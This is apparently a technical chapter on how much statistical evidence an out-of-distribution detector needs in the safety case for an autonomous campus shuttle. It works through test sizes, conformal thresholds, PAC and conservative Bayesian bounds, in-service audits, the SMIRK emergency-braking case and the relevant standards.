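The confidence level needed for each of the ten tests depends on how the results will be used. If the shuttle enters service only when all ten classes pass, 95% for each is enough, because an inadequate class would pass at most 5% of the time and the whole set can't pass more often than that. If the engineers instead keep whichever classes pass and change the route to avoid the rest, the tests need a stricter level. With all ten classes just below the limit, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 40%. Testing each class at 99.5% confidence reduces this to 5%, but requires 173 errors per class, or 1,730 in total.

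A good detector would probably fail the ten-class test. With a true detection rate of 0.99 in every class, its chance of detecting all 980 errors is about 1 in 19,000. If the test instead uses 254 errors per class and allows up to three misses in each, the chance of passing in all ten classes rises to about 6%. Separate tests are therefore realistic only for the few classes that account for most of the harm, or for a detector far better than the requirement.

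### Conformal calibration

Dangerous errors are scarce, but familiar inputs are plentiful, and conformal calibration uses them to set the alarm threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how it works for any detector that produces a score. The shuttle's allowance of one false alarm in 100 hours is one in 400 laps, so its engineers would proceed as follows:

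1. Train the detector on one set of familiar data and make no further changes to it.
2. Record 399 ordinary laps that played no part in the training, which takes about 100 hours.
3. Write down the highest unfamiliarity score from each lap.
4. For a new lap, rank its highest score among the 399 by calculating p = (1 + number of recorded laps that scored at least as high) / 400.
5. Raise an alarm if p is 1/400 or less, which happens only if the new score is higher than all the others. The threshold is therefore the highest of the 399 scores.

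If the engineers could accept ten false alarms in 400 laps, the threshold would be the tenth-highest score.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 400 laps would be equally probable in any order. The new lap is then as likely as any other to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 400. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector.

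The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 399 laps that the engineers might have recorded, but they have only one set. There is a 37% chance that its threshold gives a false alarm rate above one in 400 laps, and a 5% chance that the rate is at least three in 400. Bates and colleagues found in numerical experiments that the average guarantee can fail for a large fraction of users. They also developed a stricter calibration that holds for a chosen proportion of users, such as 95%, although it may detect fewer outliers. If the shuttle's engineers keep the highest score as the threshold, the binomial formula shows that they need 1,197 laps, or about 300 hours of driving, to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most one in 400.

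Exchangeability can also fail. Laps recorded in July don't represent January, and a van parked beside the road all morning affects many laps in a row. A fallen branch that nobody noticed could produce the highest of the 399 scores, and the detector would then accept anything that scored lower than the branch. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a calibration method for drifting and contaminated data that corrects the quantile used for the threshold without discarding any samples.

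Combining results can raise the false-alarm rate above the intended limit. The p-values of different inputs depend on one another because they all use the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues analysed a standard test that combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains anything unfamiliar. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, the test gave 20.5% false alarms instead of the intended 5%. False alarms can also add up when several detectors run together. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) accepts an input only if three detectors all accept it, each with a 5% false-alarm limit, so together they could reject up to 15% of familiar inputs.

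### No detection rate follows from familiar data

Conformal calibration does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. A random number generator calibrated in the same way as the shuttle's detector would satisfy the false-alarm guarantee but raise an alarm on about one dangerous lap in 400.

*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles* states this limit, as does *Principled OOD Detection via Multiple Testing*, which uses conformal p-values to combine several measurements from a network. The second paper's guarantee covers only the probability of rejecting a familiar input. In its experiments, earlier detectors did well in particular settings but not on every type of unfamiliar input.

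*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) combines conformal calibration with a sliding window over recent images. It tests the resulting detector on simulated emergency braking and self-driving, increasing the rain to create unfamiliar inputs. The detector gave very few false alarms and responded in less than a second. These test results are encouraging for rain in the simulator, but the calibration doesn't extend them to mirror glass or fallen carpets.

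*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims that its method guarantees a true-positive rate for OOD detection. The method monitors a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A group of autoencoders learns to reconstruct how the program's surroundings change from one moment to the next, and the detector raises an alarm when every autoencoder's reconstruction is poor compared with those from training.

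The calibration data come entirely from the training environment, so they can be used to estimate how often a familiar change would trigger an alarm, but not how unfamiliar changes would score. If a new environment produced changes that the autoencoders reconstructed well, the detector would miss them at any confidence level. The claimed detection guarantee therefore depends on a further assumption about how unfamiliar changes score.

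### PAC guarantees and their assumptions

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee means that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sampling of the data. It can cover the detection rate only if the data or the assumptions contain information about unfamiliar inputs.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, estimate the detection rate without labelling any new inputs. They use a clean collection of familiar inputs and an unlabelled mixed collection in which a share α of the inputs belongs to new classes. Suppose α is 10%, and a threshold flags 2% of the clean collection and 11.3% of the mixed one. Familiar inputs make up 90% of the mixed collection, so flagged familiar inputs account for 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% of it. The remaining 9.5% must be flagged new inputs. New inputs make up 10% of the collection, so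 the threshold detects 95% of them.

In general, if F₀, F_m and F_a are the shares of clean, mixed and new inputs that score at or below the threshold, then

F_a = [F_m − (1 − α)F₀] / α.

The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate F_a is no more than a chosen value q. Sampling error can add up to ε to the miss rate. To guarantee this with confidence 1 − δ, each collection needs

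n > ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · [(2 − α)/α]².

For a 97% detection rate at 95% confidence, one could set q to 1% and ε to 2%. The formula then gives the following sizes.

| Share of inputs that are new | Inputs needed in each collection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 216 million |
| 1 in 4,000 | 350 billion |

The last row describes the shuttle, which encounters one must-catch scenario in 1,000 hours, or 4,000 laps. The method suits the task Liu and colleagues intended it for, sorting insects from water samples, where new species may be common and a scientist can check each alarm.

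The guarantee also requires that the inputs be independent and that future new inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed collection. It requires knowing α or an upper bound on it. If a bound is used, new inputs must also tend to score at least as high as familiar ones. Fang and colleagues found that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar data. The guarantee doesn't conflict with that finding, because the mixed collection contains the new inputs.

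A poor detector can also satisfy the guarantee by rejecting almost everything. Liu and colleagues point out that the detector's quality affects only the false-alarm rate. In their experiments with small collections and few new inputs, the detection rate often fell below the 95% target, as the theory predicts.

Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, use a different method to bound the detection error for unfamiliar images. They train an autoencoder whose compressed description of each image follows a probability distribution, and they set conformal limits on the features in that description. They then draw samples from the distribution and derive the bound from how often the samples violate the limits. They check the bound on images from a driving simulator.

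Sampling can establish an error rate only for the distribution that produced the samples. The bound therefore applies to the shuttle only if the sampled descriptions represent the unfamiliar objects on its road. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might give a grey carpet the same description as an empty road, and then no number of samples would reveal the miss. The result is weaker than the term "formal verification" suggests, and a safety case that cites it should state the sampling assumption beside the bound.

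### Adding evidence from before the test

The binomial bound does not use what engineers already know about the detector. Bayesian methods include this knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution describing belief about the miss rate before the test. But when the test produces few or no misses, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution.

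Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior information. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only the lowest failure rate they consider possible and how confident they are that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the required limit. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

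Let g be the goal for the shuttle detector's miss rate, θ the prior confidence that the detector meets it, and m the limit of 1/33. After n dangerous errors without a miss, the lowest confidence that the miss rate is within the limit is

confidence = θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − m)^n].

The worst-case prior assumes that the detector either barely meets the goal or barely exceeds the limit, because these two cases are the hardest to tell apart with a clean test. The table uses a goal of 1%.

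| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% | Errors without a miss needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 37 |
| 50% | 143 |
| 10% | 249 |

The binomial bound needs 98, so the conservative method needs less than half as many when prior evidence is strong, but more when it is weak. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with 10% confidence.

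It is hard to see how the shuttle's engineers could justify 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. An OOD detector is not that kind of subsystem, and benchmark results vary too much between networks and datasets to support strong confidence either.

With 90% prior confidence and a lowest possible miss rate of 1 in 1,000, one miss raises the number of errors needed from 37 to 141. If the assessor thinks the miss rate could be as low as 1 in 10,000, the number rises to 212, because a miss is stronger evidence against a detector that was supposed to be nearly perfect.

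Salako and Muhammad warn about records that count failures without distinguishing misses from false alarms. They compared conservative analyses with and without that distinction. In one case, after a single failure of known type, no number of later successes could restore 95% confidence, but when the analysis ignored the type, enough successes could. The shuttle's log should therefore record misses and false alarms separately, which the harm equation requires anyway.

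Evidence from an earlier version of the software, or from another place of use, is weaker than it seems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues allow some credit for earlier tests if the assessor can state how confident they are that the new version or place is no more dangerous. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles in one city. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. The shuttle's operator would face a similar problem after retraining the model or buying a second shuttle for another campus.

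### The unknown profile of unfamiliar events

All these calculations assume that the test draws its cases as the road would. Software engineers call the required distribution an operational profile, which says how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario as

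∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the profile. Staged scenarios can support an estimate of this probability, they say, if the engineers use information about how often scenarios occur, both within each class and across classes. Covering every class once doesn't provide that information.

One objection is that nobody knows the profile of unfamiliar events. Engineers can estimate how often loads fall from vans, and can vary the size, colour and position of the load to match records, but they can't assign a frequency to an object that nobody has thought of.

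One response is to limit the claim to listed scenarios and allow for the rest. If a share u of the expected harm comes from unlisted scenarios, and the detector catches none of the errors there, then

overall detection rate = (1 − u) × detection rate in listed scenarios.

A detector that catches every error in the listed scenarios still fails the requirement if u is above 3%. If the engineers assume that 1% of the harm comes from unlisted scenarios, the detection rate on the list has to be about 98%, and the detector has to catch all of 145 test errors instead of all of 98. More testing of listed scenarios can't establish that u is 1%, and the evidence for that figure will probably be much weaker than for the detection rate.

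### Why a log of alarms cannot reveal misses

Once in service, shuttles encounter the real mix of conditions, including unlisted ones. Alarm records are the easiest to review, but they show only caught errors and false alarms. A collision report would show a miss, but only about one in ten uncorrected errors causes harm.

Suppose a large fleet of similar shuttles, on busier roads, has recorded 400 true alarms, each a timely response to a dangerous error. The detector raised no alarm in another 1,000,000 episodes. The operator picks 3,000 of these at random, and reviewers find no misses.

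This looks reassuring until one asks how many misses the sample could have overlooked. The reviewers saw 0.3% of the accepted episodes. If the million contained 1,000 misses, the chance that all of them lay outside the sample would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the operator can therefore rule out only numbers above about 1,000. The detection rate could be as low as

400 / (400 + 1,000) ≈ 29%.

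To support a claimed detection rate of 97%, the operator would have to rule out 13 or more misses. Reviewers would need to check about 206,000 randomly chosen episodes, a fifth of the total, and find no misses. At one minute per episode, that is about two years' work for one person.

### Targeted sampling and independent sensors

Reviewers can look first where misses are most likely, for example in low sun, near the alarm threshold or after a passenger's complaint. This helps them find misses and improve the detector, but it barely tightens the bound if most episodes remain unchecked. If they examined all 20,000 accepted episodes recorded in low sun, 980,000 others would remain. Even if they then found no misses in a random sample of 3,000 of those, the bound would still allow nearly 1,000 misses.

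A second sensor can reduce the number of episodes that need checking. Suppose the operator fits a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and records its data without connecting it to the brakes. In 950,000 of the accepted episodes, the lidar shows that nothing was in or near the shuttle's path, so the model had nothing dangerous to miss. If the operator checks a random sample of 3,000 of the remaining 50,000 and finds no misses, that rules out more than about 48 misses among the 50,000, so the detection rate is at least 89%. Checking 10,300 without finding a miss would be enough to show a rate of at least 97%.

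This argument fails if the lidar sometimes reports an empty road when something is there. The operator can test it with staged objects, including mirror glass, which may deflect the laser as well as fool the camera. The bound has to include any error rate found in that test.

The lidar can also help estimate how many misses nobody has found. Suppose it independently flagged a hazard in 380 of the 400 episodes with true alarms, or 95%, and its flags in the accepted episodes led reviewers to eight misses. If the lidar also flags 95% of the errors that the detector misses, there were about 8/0.95 = 8.4 misses, and the detection rate is about 98%. But those errors may also be the hardest for the lidar to flag. If it flagged only 20% of them, there would have been 40 misses and the detection rate would be 91%. The 95% comes from errors that the detector caught, so it doesn't show which detection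 rate is right.

The reviewers' judgements need the same scrutiny. Reviewers should apply the labelling rule from the tests and, as Salako and Muhammad require, ignore the monitor's own score. A safe stop after an alarm doesn't prove that the shuttle needed to stop. Someone has to use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, including how other road users might have reacted. If 100 of the 400 alarms turned out to be unnecessary, the lower bound from the original audit would fall from 29% to 23%.

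## Putting the metrics into the safety case

A bound on the detection rate is evidence about one component under test conditions. To support a claim about injuries on the campus road, the shuttle's engineers have to combine it with evidence about the scenarios, the brakes and how the operator will manage later changes.

### The shuttle's argument from the top claim down

The top claim is that unfamiliar scenarios cause at most 5 harms in 10 million operating hours on the campus loop, within the stated ODD, while the detector and the controlled stop are in use. The engineers break this claim into six narrower ones.

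| Claim | Metric or evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The must-catch list is adequate | Hazard analysis, campus records and the estimated rate of new scenario types | Unlisted scenarios cause at most 1% of the expected harm | Recordings show dangerous unlisted scenarios more often than the 1% allows |
| The required rate follows from the hazard limit | The harm equation, which gives a detection rate of at least 97% and at most one false alarm in 100 hours | The estimates of scenario frequency and harm are cautious | A site survey finds four times as many must-catch scenarios, so only a perfect detector would be good enough |
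| The tests represent the scenarios | Results for every row of the list, weighted by expected harm | Staged scenes are at least as hard as those on the road | The engineers tuned the detector on the same props |
| The measured bound meets the rate | 145 dangerous errors caught in time without a miss, and 300 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm | The errors are independent, and the tested versions are the ones that will enter service | The detector misses one of the 145 errors |
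| The fallback works | Stopping tests on wet, worn and sloping surfaces | Brakes, load and road stay within the tested range | A full shuttle needs 13 metres to stop in rain, where the calculation assumed 10.5 |
| The claim stays valid in service | Version records, alarm reviews and audits of accepted episodes | Someone notices when the shuttle or the campus changes | A retrained model enters service without a new test |

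The claims depend on one another, so a gap in the list of scenarios makes the detector test longer even if the detector stays the same. The engineers need 145 errors without a miss, rather than 98, because they allow 1% of the harm for unlisted scenarios. If the recordings could show only that unlisted scenarios cause less than 2% of the harm, the test would need 284 errors, or about 2,840 staged scenarios.

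The harm equation justifies the step from the six claims to the top claim, and an assessor should examine it as closely as any test result. Because it uses the same chance of harm for caught and missed errors, every row of the table could look satisfactory while the shuttle exceeds the limit.

The safety case fails on the results of the first test because the detector missed five of 50 dangerous errors. The engineers can improve the detector, or keep it and claim less for it, for instance by putting an attendant on board or limiting the shuttle to walking pace.

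### Safety monitors and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield and colleagues provide an argument template for a safety monitor. It divides the argument into claims about the machine-learning sensor, the guards that check it and the recovery actions, and it requires a justification that these parts are safe in combination. An environment guard, such as the shuttle's detector, looks for conditions unlike those the sensor was built for. A health guard checks the model's internal state or how easily its output changes. A behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits, and could, for example, raise an alarm when a pedestrian's bounding box vanishes in the middle of the road.

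One type of guard can't replace another. Attribution-based confidence, for example, changes the most influential features of an input and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues consider it suitable as a health guard but not as an environment guard, because the model may give the same answer for many similar unfamiliar inputs. In the example of the worker behind the mirror glass, the shuttle's model would probably still draw no box as the features changed, so this type of guard would indicate that the model was healthy.

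In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards, because guards need stronger assurance than the sensor they check. Most OOD detectors do use machine learning. For these, they suggest either using only algorithms that engineers can verify or arguing that the guard is reliable rather than correct. The shuttle's safety case uses the reliability argument, which is why it needs so many test errors. A guard that is easy to verify may still be useless. The runway monitor that checked four simple image properties would be easier to verify than a neural network, but it was hardly better than random rejection.

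The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Five misses in 50 errors rebut the claim that the detector meets the required rate. If an improved detector later caught all 145 errors in a test that the engineers had staged entirely on one dry afternoon, the choice of day would undercut the claim. Tests on other days could remove that doubt, but after the five misses the engineers need a better detector or a weaker claim.

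In workshops with outside experts, Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters for monitors and possible responses to them. An overzealous guard can make the wider system unsafe, so someone has to analyse the trade-off between misses and false alarms for the whole system. The same situations may be difficult for both the sensor and the guard. Giving the guard a different type of input provides some protection. Otherwise, the engineers have to justify a level of dependence between the two and include it in their calculation. A guard may also take too long, in which case a simpler one could be safer. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues from the available evidence that the system is unsafe.

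The method is weakest at deciding when the engineers have dealt with a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating a doubt's effect on confidence as a research topic, and expect that in many situations people will simply judge that the doubt is no longer significant. For the shuttle, that would be too loose in places. The difference between unlisted scenarios causing 1% and 2% of the harm nearly doubles the testing required, so "unlisted scenarios are rare" is not a precise enough answer.

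### Assurance from requirements to service

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a process for gathering the evidence as well as patterns for the argument. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied it to an emergency-braking system and describe its six stages:

1. Define the scope: the component, its surroundings and the system safety requirements that it has to satisfy.
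2. Turn those into safety requirements for the machine-learning model.
3. Specify and collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it independently on data that had no influence on training.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the whole.

AMLAS starts from system safety requirements and assumes that they are correct. The shuttle's hazard limit and must-catch list therefore have to come from outside AMLAS. If the estimated frequency of fallen loads were ten times too low, following all six stages would not reveal the error.

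The second stage needs care if the component includes a detector. As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, AMLAS always bases safety requirements on the performance and robustness of the machine-learning model. The shuttle's 97% depends on both the model and the detector, since it counts only the errors that the model makes. The engineers should write it as a separate requirement with its own evidence. If they put it under a general heading such as "robustness", good results for the model could hide a lack of results for the detector.

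*Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (Henriksson et al., 2023) proposes using OOD detection at several points in a vehicle's life. Before release, developers could use the frequency of novel inputs as one criterion for deciding whether the software is ready. When they choose or extend the ODD, they could add the novel samples to the training data. In service, the vehicle could respond to a run of novel samples by seeking a minimal risk condition, such as standing still in a safe place.

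The frequency of novelty is informative as a release criterion mainly when it is high. If the detector flags something new on every lap of the campus, the training data are probably incomplete. If it flags nothing for a month, the data may cover the campus well, or the detector may be unable to recognise what is missing from them. A low frequency should therefore count in favour of release only after staged tests have shown that the detector catches dangerous errors.

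A different problem arises if the operator wants to extend the ODD, for example to run the shuttle in the evening. The engineers could record evening drives, add the images with high scores to the training data and retrain the model until alarms became rare. This would probably improve the model, but the daytime detection rate would no longer be valid, because it was measured with the old model. The engineers would also miss any evening scenes that were difficult for the model but got low scores from the detector.

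In his thesis, Henriksson left it to further research to determine how a detector can be part of a safety argument. The SMIRK case, which he co-authored, already contained one detailed answer.

### SMIRK, a complete public safety case

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published its code, data and safety case, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They limited the ODD to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

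When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image is unfamiliar, and simple rules check that the result is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air. The car brakes only if the image passes both checks, which Borg and colleagues call a "safety cage". An OOD alarm therefore prevents braking and leaves the driver in control, whereas on the shuttle it causes braking.

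This design follows from the hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something harmless, or "ghost braking", can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. The OOD requirement addresses ghost braking by requiring the component to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data", but it sets no numerical detection rate. The closest numerical requirement is a separate limit on false positives, which may occur in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

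The autoencoder raises an alarm when the mean squared difference between the original and the restored image exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, but a strange object changed the result too little to stand out from the background. They now give it only the area around the detected pedestrian. The autoencoder was unreliable for close objects, so it is used only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once it rejects an object, that object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter.

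The unfamiliar objects in the tests were plain geometric shapes. The developers used cylinders during development and spheres and cones for internal tests. Cubes and pyramids appeared only in the final verification, which was led by engineers from another company who had not worked on the model. The verification images also showed pedestrian figures that were absent from the development data.

| Result on the verification images | Network alone | With the detector | Limit |
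|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Misses of the adult male figure, at any distance | 54 | 2,600 | None |

The network alone exceeded the false-positive limit, but the detector rejected all the remaining shapes, which brought the system well within the limit. The shapes were new and the testers were independent, so this is good evidence that the detector rejects plain shapes in this simulator.

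The detector also caused 2,762 additional misses, about nine for each false positive that it removed within 80 metres. That ratio depends on the test set, where 97% of the images showed a pedestrian. It is more worrying that all the additional misses happened within 50 metres and that 2,546 of them involved a road worker, the only adult male figure in the verification data. The development data contained men in casual and business clothes but no road worker, so the detector probably treated him as an unfamiliar object because of his clothes.

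Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, since its 3.2% miss rate is below the 7% limit. They identify children as the most difficult group, and their log of known errors covers children, partly hidden pedestrians and close objects, but not the road worker. Every pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, so the road worker should appear within 50 metres in roughly 30,700 images, about as many as the child. His miss rate would then be about 8%, which is above the limit. This estimate is also evidence against SMIRK meeting its requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Readers can find the problem only because Borg and colleagues published separate results for each group.

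The tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and prevented all but two collisions, in which the pedestrian had started 15 or 20 metres from the car. The road worker appeared in four of these encounters and in slightly varied repeats of the same four, making eight runs in all. Even if the detector wrongly prevented braking in one of every 12 encounters with him, there would be an even chance of seeing no failure in eight runs. SMIRK also never braked for a shape in 13 further scenarios. Even if those had been random, independent trials, they would show only that the success rate was at least about 79%, at 95% confidence.

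The structure of the argument makes the detector's weakness easy to overlook. In the requirements stage, the evidence that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar input is the safety cage itself. Having a detector doesn't show that it works, and the test results appear only in the verification stage. In the deployment stage, the safety cage also supports the claims that SMIRK monitors erroneous inputs and outputs and that it responds to them acceptably. The response is to leave braking to the driver, which is harmless when the rejected object is a pyramid but leaves a rejected road worker with no other protection if the driver is inattentive.

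The evidence doesn't show how the detector would respond to animals, traffic cones or blown-over bins on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing varies in their simulated scenes unless a script changes it, and that all the shapes share one simple radar signature. The design would also be wrong for the shuttle because it examines only what the network has already marked, as the model-scope monitor in the runway study does.

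### Standards and the search for a number

Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's required accuracy of 93% from an example in AMLAS, a guidance document, and used an earlier study to set the limits on misses and false positives, so none of these figures came from a standard. The team checked the 93% in its own simulator, but the AMLAS example is not evidence that the same figure is safe elsewhere.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, describes a process in which developers verify that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, estimate how likely the system is to meet them, and accept the remaining risk only if it is small enough. According to Borg and colleagues, each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Sahu and Carlan add that the standard requires data that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance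 on collecting them.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, takes a similar approach. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with methods that set high-level objectives and let the developer decide how to meet them. For aviation, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as the agency's first usable guidance for "Level 1" machine learning, which assists a person. That guidance would not be enough for a shuttle without an attendant, even if aviation guidance applied to shuttles.

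These documents change quickly. Borg and colleagues still called ISO 21448 a candidate standard in 2022, the year it was published. They also listed an ISO document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles as a future standard, and ISO/PAS 8800 came out in 2024. In aviation, the European agency has begun rulemaking, and SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324. Anyone who relies on one of these texts should check the current edition, not just an older paper's description, to see what it requires of monitoring in operation and whether it sets a numerical limit.

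There is a good argument for standard metrics. Hodge and colleagues observe that the process for deciding when a system is acceptably safe varies widely across domains, required safety levels and standards. An assessor can't compare results if one supplier reports an AUROC, another a miss rate per image and a third a count of prevented accidents. A standard could require every supplier to report what counts as a positive, which errors are in the denominator, how they chose the threshold, how many independent episodes they tested and how many alarms came in time.

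The main objection is that no single pass mark would suit every task. A false alarm stops the shuttle but prevents SMIRK from stopping, so the same false-alarm rate has different consequences. Even for one vehicle, the required detection rate changes with the number of scenarios the detector must catch and the quality of the brakes. This objection is much stronger against a universal pass mark than against common definitions. A standard that fixed the definitions and required each developer to derive the pass mark from a hazard limit would avoid most of the problem.

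### A reviewer's sequence of checks

An assessor with limited time should begin with checks that are cheap and could end the review.

1. **Compare the versions.** Do the model weights, detector, threshold and camera in the test report match those on the shuttle?
2. **Follow one alarm to its end.** What does the vehicle do, who could get hurt, and would the detector respond at all if the model drew no box?
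3. **Check that a solution exists.** If failed stops and false alarms alone exceed the hazard limit, no detector can satisfy it.
4. **Recalculate the detection rate from the raw counts.** Ask for the number of dangerous errors, the number of timely alarms and the rule that defines both. A supplier who can provide only percentages hasn't supplied enough evidence.
5. **Find the worst row.** Look at each scenario and each group of people separately, with and without the detector. In SMIRK's results, this check leads straight to the road worker.
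6. **Trace a few test scenes back to their origin.** Find out who chose the props, on which day they staged the scene, and whether the developers had seen either before they fixed the threshold.
7. **Recalculate the bound.** Use the number of independent episodes and the number of misses that the test plan allowed in advance.
8. **Watch the fallback work** with a full load on a wet road, and compare the stopping distance with the one in the calculation.
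9. **Write a one-page counter-case.** If the developers can't answer it from the existing evidence, they have found their next test.

The assessor should also ask who can take the shuttle out of service, and on what evidence. If the safety case doesn't specify this, there is no practical way to respond when one of its assumptions fails.

### Changes that reopen the case

Some changes affect only part of the argument, so the operator needn't start again each time.

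| Change | What it can alter | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The model's errors and, for many detectors, the unfamiliarity scores | Threshold calibration, the detection test and the false-alarm test, using scenes that played no part in the retraining |
| New threshold | The detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the time of each alarm | Both tests, on scenes and laps that the engineers did not use to choose the threshold |
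| New camera, lens or mounting | Every image, and so both the errors and the scores | The same tests as for new weights, and the distances at which objects come into view |
| New area or route | The must-catch list, how often each scenario occurs, and the ordinary scenery | The site survey, the required rate, the false-alarm test and staged tests of any new scenarios |
| New fallback or speed limit | The last useful moment for an alarm, the share of stops that fail and the harm from false alarms | Stopping tests, the required rate and a recount of which recorded alarms came in time |

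Bloomfield and colleagues warn that, for a guard based on learned confidence, any change to the model requires recalibrating the threshold, which may be impractical in some applications. An operator who wants monthly model updates should find out before launch whether the staff can stage enough dangerous errors every month to recalibrate. If they can't, the realistic choice is to update less often or give the detector less credit.

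The safety case can also need revision when nobody has changed the shuttle. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log violations of its safety requirements during operation, and they want an update strategy that covers how to respond immediately, assess the problem and correct it. The shuttle's engineers can set some triggers in advance. For example, 16 or more false alarms in 1,000 hours should prompt an investigation, because the chance of that many at the permitted rate is slightly below 5%.

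One confirmed miss is a much stronger signal. On the shuttle's figures, a detector at the required rate misses one dangerous error about every 330,000 operating hours. A shuttle that runs ten hours a day would take 90 years to run that long, so the chance of a miss in its first year is only about 1%. If a miss occurs, whether or not it injures anyone, the operator should assume that an estimate in the safety case is wrong. The operator should then put an attendant on board or stop the service until the engineers have found out which estimate it is.
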